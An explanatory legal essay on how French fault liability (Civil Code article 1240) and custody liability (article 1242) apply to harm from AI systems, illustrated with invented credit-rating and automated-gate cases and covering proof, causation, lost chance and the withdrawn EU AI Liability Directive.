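# French fault liability (Civil Code, article 1240) and harms caused by AI

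## What the fault clause requires and whose conduct it reaches

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code is the general rule on compensation between people who have no contract with each other. It requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it. The rule has been in the Code since 1804, and courts apply it to almost any activity that lacks a special regime, from badly stowed containers to breaches of planning rules. Its wording does not exclude harm caused through a machine.

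The fault clause matters for AI partly because EU law has no general civil liability regime for AI systems, as *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) notes. The European Commission proposed a directive to ease proof in fault claims but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. Someone harmed by an AI system in France therefore relies mainly on the Civil Code's rules on fault (article 1240), liability for things in one's custody (article 1242) and product liability (articles 1245 and following).

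Two invented cases help to test the rule. In the credit case, a rating firm sells reports on the solvency of businesses and produces them with an AI system bought from a software company. One report wrongly describes a small manufacturing company, the supplier, as insolvent. A customer of the rating firm reads the report and gives a contract to someone else instead. In the gate case, a warehouse operator uses a gate that an AI system opens and closes using camera images. A manufacturer sold the gate and the AI system together. One evening the gate closes on a passer-by and breaks her arm. In both cases, nobody told the AI system to do what it did, and nobody can fully explain why it did it.

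### What the victim must prove

Article 1240 makes people liable for damage caused by their fault. Article 1241 makes them liable for their negligence and imprudence as well as for their deliberate acts.

Articles 1240 and 1241 were numbered 1382 and 1383 until October 2016, and older judgments and textbooks cite them that way. The number 1382 now belongs to a rule on judicial presumptions, which lets a court accept serious, precise and concordant clues as proof. A recent judgment that cites article 1382 is therefore more likely to be about evidence than about fault.

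The victim has to prove a fault, damage, and a causal link between them. The Paris Court of Appeal restates these conditions for AI in the 1 June 2025 version of its practice note *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?*. The note is not binding. The court wrote it to give practitioners initial guidance on assessing losses from AI, and described it as provisional because there was no established case law and French legislation was about to change.

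Fault means conduct that breaks a legal duty or falls short of what a reasonable person would have done. The test is objective, so a defendant can be at fault even if he was incapable of seeing that his conduct was wrong. But the court takes the circumstances into account. According to the Université d'Orléans' course text *La responsabilité pour faute*, it compares what the defendant did with what a prudent person would have done in exactly his position. In a 2005 case, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, found no fault in a goalkeeper who cleared the ball hard and hit an opponent on the temple, because he had not broken the rules of the game. Where the defendant behaved as a prudent person would have, the victim bears the loss as one of the risks of life. This can happen with AI, since a system can produce a harmful output even when everyone involved acted sensibly.

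If a specific regulation governs the activity, the comparison with a prudent person becomes largely unnecessary. Breach of the regulation is itself the fault.

The fault need not be serious. The jurist Jean Domat wrote in 1694 that people must make good the losses they cause by imprudence or ignorance, however slight the lapse. He gave the example of a man who plays pall-mall where people pass by and injures one of them. In modern law, the Paris Court of Appeal likewise states that any fault, however minor, obliges the person who committed it to compensate for all the damage. The award depends on the victim's loss, not the degree of blame, so a small mistake in a widely used AI system could be very expensive.

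According to the Université d'Orléans text, however, a pure omission is a fault only if a specific rule required action. This limit does not apply to carelessness in the course of an activity. A driver who fails to check that a child is wearing a seat belt is negligent, even though his fault is an omission. A software company that keeps selling and maintaining a system while ignoring reports of errors seems much more like the driver than a bystander. It is harder to argue that a company was at fault if it sold a system years ago and has had nothing to do with it since.

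The damage must be direct and certain, but the law does not limit the kinds of interest it protects. The Paris note lists material, financial and non-financial harm. A broken arm qualifies, and so does purely economic loss, such as a lost contract where no person or property was harmed. French law is more generous on economic loss than neighbouring systems. English courts, for example, generally refuse to compensate it in negligence unless the defendant had assumed some responsibility towards the claimant. The supplier in the credit case would still have to show that it would have won the contract, or at least had a real chance of winning it.

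The victim must also show that the fault caused the damage, and the Paris court expects AI's "black box" character to create the most difficulty here.

### Contract or article 1240

The courts reserve the clause for third parties, meaning people who have no contract with the person they are suing. In 1804 it was open to anyone who suffered damage through another's fault, but according to the Université d'Orléans text, the courts have restricted it in this way for more than a century. Parties to a contract have already agreed what each owes the other, and often how much is payable if something goes wrong. A claim under article 1240 would let one of them escape those terms.

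If the rating firm loses customers because the AI system is poor, it must normally sue the software company on their contract. A customer who paid for a false report must normally sue the rating firm on their contract too. The supplier has no contract with either company, so it can sue both under article 1240. The passer-by has no contract with the warehouse operator or the gate manufacturer and can also sue both under that article.

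A third party may even rely on the breach of a contract between other people if the breach caused the third party's loss. Suppose the software company had promised the rating firm to test each new version of the system on small businesses, and skipped the test. The supplier may cite the broken promise as the fault, even though it was not a party to that contract.

In a similar case, decided on 11 January 2023, the Cour de cassation considered the renewal of a public contract for waste treatment. The special clauses of the existing contract required its holder to give the public authority accurate figures on staff and wages, so that rival bidders could estimate their costs. The court held that a contract holder commits a fault when it withholds such essential information that it alone possesses. The case also resembles the credit case in that the complaint is about bad information and the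 loss is purely commercial.

The supplier might face another obstacle if the rating firm had published its rating instead of sending it to a customer. French law has separate rules for abuses of freedom of expression, and where they apply, the victim cannot bring an ordinary fault claim instead. The rating firm could argue that those rules apply.

### Why the AI system cannot be the defendant

The chapter *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA* (Éditions ENI) explains that only a natural or legal person can be liable under articles 1240 and 1241. A company can commit a fault, own assets and pay damages because it has legal personality. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be at fault in law, even if people say it made the mistake. The Paris Court of Appeal states categorically that the personal liability of a "robot" can never arise, under these articles or otherwise.

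In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they caused. Companies offered a precedent, since they too are persons only because the law treats them as such. The Paris court reports that intergovernmental bodies have since unanimously rejected the idea, and it gives two objections. The first is that an AI system would be both an object, owned through intellectual property rights, and a legal subject with its own rights and duties. The second is that the businesses behind the system might escape responsibility.

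The second objection seems to me-free law the stronger one.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read "The second objection is the stronger one."]

The Éditions ENI chapter explains that if the AI system alone were liable, the people who wrote its code or supplied its training data would face no sanction, and an owner could give the system enough money to go on causing damage. Le Club des juristes (2024), a French legal think tank, doubts that an AI system could pay damages. Someone would have to fund it, and whoever did so can already be sued.

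### The faults of providers, deployers and users

The claimant therefore has to find a fault by a person or company connected with the output. The main candidates are what the EU's AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. In the credit case, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the rating firm. In the gate case, they are the manufacturer and the warehouse operator.

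A provider may be at fault long before the system produces a harmful output. The Éditions ENI chapter mentions clumsy coding and corrupted training data. The software company might have trained its system on records that confuse companies with similar names, or never tested it on businesses as small as the supplier. It might have known that scores were unreliable for young companies and failed to warn the rating firm, or received complaints about false reports of insolvency and corrected nothing. The gate manufacturer might have tested its cameras only in daylight, or left out a simple pressure sensor that would have stopped the gate regardless of the AI system's output.

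The deployer's faults are usually easier to see from outside. The rating firm may have chosen a system designed for consumer loans, or ignored an instruction to have a person review every finding of insolvency. French insolvency judgments appear in a public bulletin, so an employee could have checked the finding in a few minutes. The supplier therefore has a promising argument that no prudent rating firm would send out such a damaging statement unchecked, and this argument does not depend on how the AI system works. The warehouse operator may have left a camera dirty, switched off a safety device or disregarded earlier near misses. If it did none of these things, the passer-by's fault claim against it is much weaker.

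Individual users can be at fault too, typically by relying on output they should have checked. For example, an analyst at the rating firm might forward the report even though recent accounts on her desk contradict it. Her employer will often be the more useful defendant, since article 1242 also makes employers answer for their employees.

The legal profession has said the most about what checking involves. Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an October 2025 white paper in which the Paris Bar warned that lawyers may be liable for wrong information from AI systems. On 13 March 2026 the national bar body added that lawyers who use AI content without proper verification risk disciplinary proceedings. These texts do not govern rating analysts, but a court could reasonably expect similar care from any professional whose clients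 rely on the result.

The Éditions ENI chapter argues that fault liability is technically and ethically ill suited to AI, because many parties could be at fault and the system's reasoning is so hard to recover. That goes too far for the credit case, where the missing check can be identified without examining the system's internal workings. The argument is more persuasive for a gate whose operator followed every instruction and whose manufacturer holds all the technical records.

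### Breach of the AI Act as a fault

According to the Paris note, breach of any obligation in the AI Act may constitute a fault, which fits the general French approach to specific regulations. This would seem to make fault easier to prove, because the victim would no longer need to persuade the court that a prudent company would have acted differently. The victim would still have to prove damage and causation.

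The shortcut is narrow for now because the most useful duties, those for high-risk systems, do not yet apply, so a defendant cannot breach them. They include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and deployers must also follow the instructions for use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in products covered by Annex I.

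If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, these duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Even after 2027, the supplier may gain little. The high-risk category covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) points out, but the supplier is a company. A sole trader with the same complaint would have a better argument.

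The obstacle in the gate case is that the July 2026 regulation moved machinery, which would normally include a powered gate, out of the part of Annex I to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover AI systems with a safety function, so whether they cover the gate's system may depend largely on whether the manufacturer intended it to detect people in the way or only to open the gate for lorries. Until the new requirements apply, the passer-by can look for a specific breach of the existing machinery safety rules.

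Some parts of the AI Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices and the duty on providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff. The literacy duty might help a claimant if the rating firm had put untrained employees in charge of the system. The ordinary duty of prudence does not depend on the AI Act, so a company that releases a barely tested system in 2026 can be at fault under article 1241 even though the Act's detailed testing requirements start later.

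### French judgments on AI errors

The French rulings of 2025 and 2026 that mention AI errors mostly concern documents filed in court. Morgan Lewis collects the main ones:

| Court and date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grenoble Administrative Tribunal, 3 and 9 December 2025 | Claimants filed unclear or legally unsound papers apparently written with AI | The tribunal criticised the papers, but their origin did not affect the result |
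| Périgueux Judicial Tribunal, 18 December 2025 | Pleadings contained unreliable case references | The court asked for references to be checked in future |
| Orléans Administrative Tribunal, 29 December 2025 | A lawyer cited case law that did not match the references or the argument | The tribunal told the lawyer to verify references in future |
| Rennes Administrative Tribunal, 28 and 30 January 2026 | AI-drafted claims lacked necessary detail or went to a court without jurisdiction | The tribunal rejected the claims |
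| Bordeaux Administrative Court of Appeal, 26 February 2026 | A similar problem with references arose | The court repeated the Orléans warning word for word |

Anyone looking up the Périgueux decision should know that Fidal's *Newsletter* (2026) gives it a different docket number from Morgan Lewis.

As of March 2026, no French court had sanctioned a lawyer for relying on invented citations. That may have changed since. In October, Keraudren (2026) warned in *Justice : les recours rédigés avec l'IA peuvent coûter cher* that AI-drafted claims can prove costly.

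These decisions concern how people use AI in litigation, and none applied article 1240 to an autonomous AI output. They matter to a fault claim mainly because the courts repeatedly insist that users verify what they rely on. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* describes judges as gradually developing a liability shared between designers and users, but the French rulings above do not establish one.

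A German court has ruled on a case closer to the supplier's credit case. According to *« Nul n'a besoin de l'IA pour effectuer des recherches en ligne »*, it held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The decision does not bind French courts or interpret article 1240, but the basic complaint in both cases is that a company showed an AI system's false statement to people who were likely to believe it.

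## Proving fault and causation when the system is opaque

The supplier can show the court a false report, and the passer-by can produce an X-ray of her arm, but neither piece of evidence establishes how anyone behaved. To win under article 1240, the victim has to prove what a careful provider or deployer would have done, what this one did, and that the lapse produced the harmful output. The victim may lack evidence on each of these points if the system is opaque, meaning that nobody can reconstruct how it got from input to output in a way that explains the output.

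Each gap requires different evidence. Technical standards, instructions for use and competitors' usual practices help establish what a careful company would have done. Most records of what this company did are in its own files, which the victim has never seen. Even the company may not know whether the lapse produced the output.

The victim must also show that the output caused the damage, but this is usually easy. The supplier's lost customer can testify about why it chose someone else, and the cause of the passer-by's broken arm is not in dispute.

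### Why a harmful output does not prove a fault

Even a carefully built system is sometimes wrong. According to the Paris note, AI models trained on large amounts of data are probabilistic, so their output is only ever a probable result. Suppose careful development reduces false findings of insolvency to one in 5,000 (an invented figure) and no competitor does better. The supplier may be that one case, and the report on it would look the same as one produced by a careless company.

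A run of errors is better evidence of fault than a single error. If the software company had received forty complaints about errors involving businesses with similar names, a prudent company would have investigated them. The supplier could use a few emails to prove that the software company did not.

### The argument that fault is unsuited to AI

Some French scholars think fault is the wrong basis for these claims. Simonyan (2021), in *Le droit face à l'intelligence artificielle*, a Lyon thesis comparing French and Armenian law, accepts that article 1240 is broad enough to cover simpler systems. Deep learning is more difficult, in Simonyan's account, because the programmer does not define the range of data and the system keeps changing in use. A reasonable programmer therefore cannot foresee the harm, and the more autonomous the system is, the less its designer can be blamed.

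Simonyan contrasts deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples with the right answer. The distinction is imprecise, because engineers often train deep networks on labelled examples and many systems stop learning once they are released. The legal concern remains, however, because some systems make errors that no careful developer would have predicted.

Simonyan also argues that programmers have no settled duties by which to judge their conduct. Ethics charters are general and do not bind a judge. A professional code would help only partly, since the Cour de cassation has held that an accountant who breaches the profession's code does not necessarily commit a civil fault.

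Vial (2022), in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle et responsabilité civile*, a Burgundy-Franche-Comté thesis, argues that articles 1240 and 1241 are inapplicable. He reasons that an AI system is not a person, that it can cause damage without a fault by its designer, distributor or user, and that nobody has settled who owes the duty of care. For example, if a car with no driver or passenger hits someone, it is unclear whose prudence the court should examine. He thinks always choosing the owner or user would stretch the statute too far.

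His point about personality does not defeat the supplier's claim, because that claim is against two companies. He is right that damage can occur without fault, but this is true of every activity. Article 1240 still applies to football, for example, even though the goalkeeper in the 2005 case was not at fault.

Uncertainty about who owes the duty is a weaker argument now than it was in 2022, because the AI Act has since defined providers and deployers. According to the Paris note, article 25 of the Act also allocates responsibilities along the chain of companies behind a system. Sénéchal (2023), in *Quelles responsabilités pour le recours à l'IA dans l'exploitation du robot ?*, expected such preventive rules to help victims by setting out in advance how companies must build and use complex products.

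The best reply to Simonyan is in the thesis itself, which lists faults that a court can find whatever kind of learning the system uses. These include releasing a product without testing it, having no quality management for its software, and leaving out the code that would make a care robot stop when it meets a person. A claimant can prove each of these faults without explaining any of the system's outputs.

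Opacity may even support a finding of fault. Simonyan would not allow doctors to use deep learning, because they could not tell the patient how much weight the system gave to each kind of data. By the same reasoning, a prudent warehouse operator might not let a system it cannot supervise control a heavy gate. This would be much harder to argue for a credit report, which a person can easily check.

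It is harder to say what a deployer should do with an output it cannot assess. In a medical case decided in 2000, the Cour de cassation held that a doctor who chooses between treatments is not liable if the science of the time favoured neither. A professional who follows or rejects an AI recommendation should likewise not be at fault merely because the choice turned out badly. Simonyan, drawing on the jurist Laurène Mazeau, asks instead whether the doctor should reasonably have looked further. The rating firm probably should have, because a public bulletin of insolvency judgments was available.

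The scholars are right only about cases where everyone took sensible precautions and the system still failed, which is a narrower group than their conclusions suggest.

### Why causation is harder

Suppose the supplier proves that the software company never tested its system on small businesses. The company can answer that the system would have passed the test, or that a corrupted record supplied by someone else caused the false report. The claimant knows about the lapse and the output but cannot see what happened between them, which is why the Paris court expects causation to be the main difficulty.

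French law requires a direct and certain link. Simonyan describes three theories for choosing among several possible causes:

- Under the theory of proximate cause, the last event before the damage counts. This is the worst theory for victims of AI, since the system's own operation will usually come after any human mistake.
- Under the theory of adequate cause, the court looks for the event that made the damage likely in the ordinary course of things. This is difficult to apply to a system that behaves unpredictably.
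- Under the theory of equivalence of conditions, every event without which the damage would not have happened is a cause.

Simonyan considers equivalence of conditions the best fit, and cites a 2003 judgment in which the Cour de cassation held that having several causes for a loss does not prevent the victim from recovering all of it from the person who started the chain. On that approach, the software company could not escape liability just because the rating firm should have checked the report. The supplier would still have to show that the software company's lapse was one of the causes.

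Courts have sometimes held a whole group liable when its members acted together and nobody could tell which of them caused the damage. Simonyan doubts that this doctrine of collective fault covers a provider and a deployer, because their activities differ.

Opacity matters much less when the lapse came after the system produced its output. If the rating firm should have reviewed the report, the court only has to ask whether an employee checking the insolvency bulletin would have noticed that the supplier was not in it. Similarly, an engineer can fit the missing pressure sensor to the gate and see whether the gate stops.

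Even when the lapse came earlier, an expert can test the system from outside. She could run the same version of the system on the same data, run it again with the suspected mistake corrected, and compare the results. If the finding of insolvency disappears once she removes the records of a company with a similar name, confusion between the two companies probably caused the error. If the results vary from one run to the next, she can repeat the test many times. She can do this only if someone has kept the data and that version of the system.

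### Court orders, experts and trade secrets

A French judge can order measures to preserve or establish evidence before any claim on the merits begins, if the applicant has a legitimate reason. A passer-by injured by an AI-controlled gate, for example, should apply quickly, because a routine update could replace the software that closed it.

The defendants may object that their code, training data and test results are trade secrets, but that objection is not decisive. Simonyan relies on a 2012 judgment in which the Cour de cassation told judges to ask whether the evidence is indispensable to proving the case and whether producing it is proportionate to the opposing interests. In a 2017 judgment, the Cour de cassation required a similar balance when a court appoints an expert bound by professional secrecy to examine the evidence.

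Simonyan considers a court-appointed expert the best compromise. The expert can examine the system and answer the judge's questions without giving the supplier the code. An expert who unlawfully reveals a secret faces up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

Some obstacles would remain. The software company may say, perhaps truthfully, that it has no explanation to hand over. It may also prefer losing the case to revealing how its product works, especially if the product is worth far more than the supplier's contract.

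The records that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and automatic logs, would give an expert more evidence to examine. Fassi (2026), in *IA à haut risque*, argues that the deployer's duties under article 26 of the Act are in substance duties of proof, which companies must prepare for before they take effect. But these duties do not apply yet, and they may not cover the systems in either invented case.

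Victims do not automatically receive the records that the AI Act requires companies to keep. The European Commission pointed out in 2022, when the Act was still a draft, that it gave injured people no right of access to this information. Missing records are also of limited use to a victim, because failing to keep a required log is a fault but not the cause of the injury.

### Judicial presumptions

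A court does not always need a full explanation of the system. The Paris court suggests that judges could use judicial presumptions, under the current article 1382, to make causation easier to prove in AI cases.

A court can presume causation from little evidence. In a 1978 judgment cited by Simonyan, someone fell in a shop at a spot where there were bits of pastry on the floor, and this was enough for the court to presume that the pastry had caused the fall. In the credit case, the supplier might show that it shares a name with an insolvent company, that other businesses with namesakes received false reports, and that the errors stopped after an update.

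Simonyan is not convinced that judges would go this far in a fault claim. They have presumed causation more often in cases about things in someone's custody or defective products. For example, the EU Court of Justice accepted in 2017 that a short delay between a vaccination and an illness, no personal or family history of it and a significant number of similar cases could together be enough. Simonyan thinks defect suits presumptions better than fault does because it is more objective. Simonyan also sees signs of judges' reluctance in French criminal rulings about Google.

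This seems too pessimistic. Once the fault is proved, the only issue left is whether it led to the output, and the same clues would be relevant if the claim were about a defect. Criminal cases are also a poor guide, since courts interpret offences strictly. Simonyan mentions a 1965 medical case in which judges presumed that a doctor's fault had caused a patient's disability, despite the objection that experts had called the inference hypothetical.

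But article 1382 does not oblige a judge to draw the inference. A claimant with good clues may still lose.

### Compensation for a lost chance

Sometimes the evidence shows only that careful conduct would probably have prevented the damage. French courts can then compensate the victim for the lost chance of avoiding it.

The following figures are invented. With a correct report, the supplier would have won the contract and made €200,000 in profit. The rating firm should have had a person review the report, and a reviewer would have had a 60% chance of catching the error. The award is 60% of €200,000, or €120,000. If the supplier had only a 50% chance of winning the contract with a correct report, the award would fall to €60,000.

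The full court of the Cour de cassation confirmed in *Assemblée plénière — 27 juin 2025* (2025) that an award for a lost chance is a share of the whole damage, set by the size of that chance. The award cannot equal the full benefit the victim hoped for. Lefebvre Dalloz, a legal publisher, reports that the court applied the same limit in a 2025 case about a success fee lost when a contract ended early.

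In the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 683* (2025), the full court held that a judge may, after inviting the parties to comment, look for a lost chance even if the victim claimed the entire loss. A judge who finds a lost chance cannot refuse to compensate it just because the victim asked only for full compensation.

This could be very useful against an opaque system, because error rates can often be measured even when individual errors cannot be explained. Suppose that proper testing would have reduced false findings of insolvency from 50 to 20 in every 10,000 reports. Testing would have prevented 30 of every 50 errors, so the supplier could argue that the software company's failure to test properly deprived it of a 60% chance of a correct report. A court might not accept this argument, and the supplier would still have to prove the fault first and support the percentage with evidence.

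### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission's *Directive sur la responsabilité en matière d'IA* (2022) would have turned some of this discretion into rules. It dealt only with proof and left each country's definition of fault unchanged. The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof, fearing this would discourage innovation.

A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. Someone who had not yet sued would first have had to ask the company for the evidence, be refused, and show the court that a claim was plausible. The order could have covered only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant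 rebutted the presumption.

The directive also contained a presumption that the fault had led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one. The claimant needed to meet three conditions:

1. The defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant could prove this, or the court could presume it after a refusal to disclose.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
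3. The output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found proof excessively difficult. In either case, the defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

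The passer-by might have benefited. The Commission's examples included a person injured after a defendant ignored instructions meant to prevent injury, and a system used outside its intended limits, such as a gate approved only for daylight but left running at night.

The supplier would have gained less. A system that rates companies is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so a court could not have ordered disclosure. The Commission also meant to exclude cases where an AI system only gave information or advice to a person who then caused the damage by acting on it, so the defendants would have argued that the customer made the decision. The supplier could have replied that the software company's fault still caused the damage through an AI output, but it would have had to win that argument before relying on the presumption.

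French law already allows judges to presume causation, so the main change would have been to require them to do so when the conditions were met. The "reasonably likely" standard also looks easier to meet than the requirement of serious, precise and concordant clues.

Critics doubted that the scheme would work alongside national law. Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, preferred strict liability (liability without fault) for high-risk systems, with a single operator answerable for the damage. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, *Legal Analysis of the Study "Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability"* (2025), the study found the directive complex and vague. It also found that the directive introduced ideas such as "objective fault" that clashed with national doctrines, and that national courts might have ignored it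 in practice.

That criticism is less worrying for France than for some other countries, because French law already treats fault objectively. The directive also set only a minimum, so France could have kept any rule that was better for victims.

Political support was also weak. The European Parliament's page on the proposal's history, *AI liability directive*, records that the internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states when it announced the likely withdrawal in February 2025. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is an odd reason to withdraw it,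 since the Commission had proposed it partly to prevent fragmentation, and 27 national systems still govern fault claims about AI.

French judges can still order evidence, appoint experts, presume causation and compensate a lost chance, but no AI-specific rule requires them to presume anything in a fault claim. The Commission warned in 2022 that courts would adapt existing rules case by case to reach fair results, and that companies would struggle to predict or insure their liability. Two French courts could disagree about whether the same forty complaints prove causation. Because the law leaves that assessment to the trial judge, an appeal to the Cour de cassation may not resolve the disagreement.

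## Liability for things in one's custody as an alternative

Court orders, presumptions and awards for a lost chance still require the victim to prove fault. Article 1242 of the Civil Code removes that requirement by making people liable for damage done by things in their custody, and French courts have built a general rule of strict liability on that phrase. The victim must show that a thing caused the damage and that the defendant was its custodian, but it does not matter how carefully the defendant behaved.

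### How the courts built the rule

For most of the nineteenth century the phrase had no effect of its own. Lawyers read it as an introduction to the neighbouring rules on animals and collapsing buildings, so anyone hurt by a machine had to prove a fault. Delebecque's *La responsabilité du fait des choses* reports that injured workers struggled to do this as industry mechanised. Sometimes the employer was not at fault.

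The Teffaine case, decided on 16 June 1896, arose when a steam engine exploded on a tug and killed a mechanic. The lower courts traced the explosion to a bad weld. The Cour de cassation held the tug's owner liable for the engine as a thing in his custody, and ruled that he could not escape liability by proving that the builder was at fault or that the defect was hidden. A company sued over an AI system it bought might make the same two arguments.

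In 1897 the jurists Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand argued that the Code's phrase about things in one's custody should apply generally. Parliament gave work accidents their own compensation scheme the following year, but the courts kept the new reading for other accidents. In Jand'heur, a traffic case decided on 13 February 1930, the Cour de cassation confirmed that a custodian cannot escape liability by proving that he did nothing wrong. The courts also refused to limit the rule to dangerous things, or to distinguish things guided by a human hand from other things. The refusal to require human guidance matters for AI, since an AI-controlled gate can close with nobody guiding it.

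According to the Université d'Orléans course text, article 1242 now applies only where Parliament has not created a special regime. Parliament created one for road accident victims in 1985, in a statute known as the Badinter Act, so the driverless car that worried Vial would usually fall under that Act.

### What the victim has to show

Almost any object can be a "thing", including the floor of a flat. The victim must prove that it was at least partly the instrument of the damage. The court presumes this if the thing was moving and touched the person or property harmed.

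If the thing was still, the victim has to show that it played an active part, usually by showing that its position, condition or behaviour was abnormal. In 2012 the Cour de cassation rejected a claim by a man who had tripped over a low concrete wall outside a shop. The wall was in good condition, and its white paint stood out against the dark tarmac. A glass wall that shatters when someone walks into it is abnormal, because intact glass should withstand the impact.

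A custodian can be liable for an abnormal thing even if it did not start the accident. In a case decided in 2023, a seven-year-old child fell from the fifth floor of a block of flats and hit the end of a banister, where a missing protective ball had left a metal rod exposed. The owners' association was liable for the banister even though the banister had not caused the fall. Contact is not essential either. Simonyan cites a 2004 case in which waves from a passing boat drowned someone.

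The custodian is the person with the power to use, direct and control the thing. This definition comes from the Franck ruling of 2 December 1941, which held that the owner of a stolen car was no longer its custodian when the thief caused an accident. Courts presume that the owner is the custodian, but the owner can rebut this by proving that someone else had taken over these powers. In 2020, however, the Cour de cassation held that an eleven-year-old who had used a gun without the owners' knowledge had not acquired direction and control of it, because the owners could have locked it away.

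A custodian escapes liability entirely only by proving force majeure, an outside event that he could neither foresee nor resist. A bug in his own AI system would not qualify, because it is not an outside event. An attack by hackers might qualify, but a company that had ignored security warnings would struggle to show that the attack was unforeseeable.

The victim's own fault usually only reduces the award. In a 2016 case, a passenger tried to climb back onto a departing train after the doors had closed. The railway company could not plead force majeure, because it often met this behaviour and could have prevented it with platform staff or different doors, but the passenger's fault did reduce its liability. On 29 May 2026 the full court removed this defence in some cases of bodily injury. According to Gazette du Palais (2026), the change concerns professional organisers of sport or leisure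 activities who failed to give the necessary safety instructions, so it would not help someone injured by a warehouse gate.

### Whether software can be a "thing"

French authors disagree about whether article 1242 covers AI systems that have no body of their own. Philippe Brun limits the rule to tangible objects. Philippe Le Tourneau argues that intangible property does not cause damage directly, because the damage comes from what people do with it. Vial thinks this point is almost enough by itself to exclude AI systems, except perhaps those that act through a robot.

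Muriel Fabre-Magnan takes a broader view of custody, in which it depends less on physically handling a thing than on the power to supervise it and prevent it from causing harm, and someone can have that power over software.

French courts have disagreed about whether this liability covers intangible things. A Lyon court applied the rule to electric current in 1954, and in 1992 a Paris court accepted that a live television image was a thing, partly because it could be recorded and archived. But in 2014 the Paris Court of Appeal held that nobody can have custody of an e-mail. The court said that only the medium carrying the e-mail can be in someone's custody, and that any damage an e-mail causes necessarily results from human action.

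According to Alma Signorile, an intangible AI system could be treated as part of the tangible machine or computer it runs on. This works well for a robot. It is more artificial in Simonyan's example of phone software that orders a home's heating to rise to a harmful level, since the phone is only where the software happens to be. Simonyan would rather apply the rule to the software itself, because an AI system can set off damage in a way that a piece of information cannot.

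That seems right for the heating, where nobody makes a decision between the software's command and the harm. Le Tourneau's objection is much stronger when a person reads the output and decides what to do.

Article 1243 of the justice ministry's *Projet de réforme de la responsabilité civile* (2017) would have limited liability for things in one's custody to "choses corporelles". The preliminary draft of April 2016 contained the same limit, which Dejean de La Batie (2016) translates as "tangible things" in *Proposals Reforming French Civil Liability*. Most of the article would have written existing case law into the Code, including the presumption for moving things and the Franck definition of a custodian.

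Bigot and Reichardt (2020), in *Rapport d'information sur la responsabilité civile*, blamed resistance to the reform on other proposals, such as a new civil fine and changes to the rules on road accidents, and recommended going ahead with the less controversial parts. A week later, Bas, Bigot and colleagues (2020), in *Proposition de loi portant réforme de la responsabilité civile*, put a shorter version before the Senate. They kept the limit to tangible things so that strict liability would not spread too far, and acknowledged that this limit went beyond the case law. A claimant could quote that admission as evidence that the present law contains no such limit.

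Neither text became law. Knetsch (2022), in *France*, reported that the reform had made no progress in 2021 and had reached a dead end. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à adapter le droit de la responsabilité civile* (2023) had only one article and did not revive the full reform. In February 2026 the Ministère de la Justice (2026) was working on a different part of the Code, the law of special contracts. The courts therefore still have to decide whether software is a thing.

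### Whether anyone controls an autonomous system

Even for a tangible machine, custody is hard to establish if nobody decides what the machine does. Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade sets out the argument that a machine escapes human control once its programming no longer fixes its actions in advance. If so, nobody has custody of it and article 1242 cannot apply. Vial also thinks that autonomy undermines the idea of control.

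Jean-Sébastien Borghetti proposes instead that the custodian be whoever takes the initiative of putting the system into operation, even if that person then loses control of it. Simonyan supports this approach and compares AI systems to animals. Under article 1243, the owner or user of an animal is liable even if it has strayed or escaped. But that rule covers only animals, and Simonyan accepts that extending it to AI would require a new provision.

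A court could probably reach much the same result without one. The tug's owner in Teffaine was liable even though he controlled only the use of the engine, not the explosion. Vial himself notes that courts have treated people incapable of understanding their actions as custodians, so a company should not need to understand an AI system's reasoning to have custody of it. The power to decide where the system runs and to switch it off should be enough.

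Defendants may cite a 2013 ruling on search suggestions, in which the Cour de cassation described the process as automatic and its results as random. But the court was deciding whether the search engine's operator had meant to make the statements, and intent is irrelevant to custody.

The harder problem is that control may be split between two companies. Anne-Sophie Choné-Grimaldi and Philippe Glaser observe that the manufacturer or designer, not the user, has the skill to update a program. Simonyan adds that the designer may also keep using the system by collecting data while the customer runs it.

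### How to show that an output is abnormal

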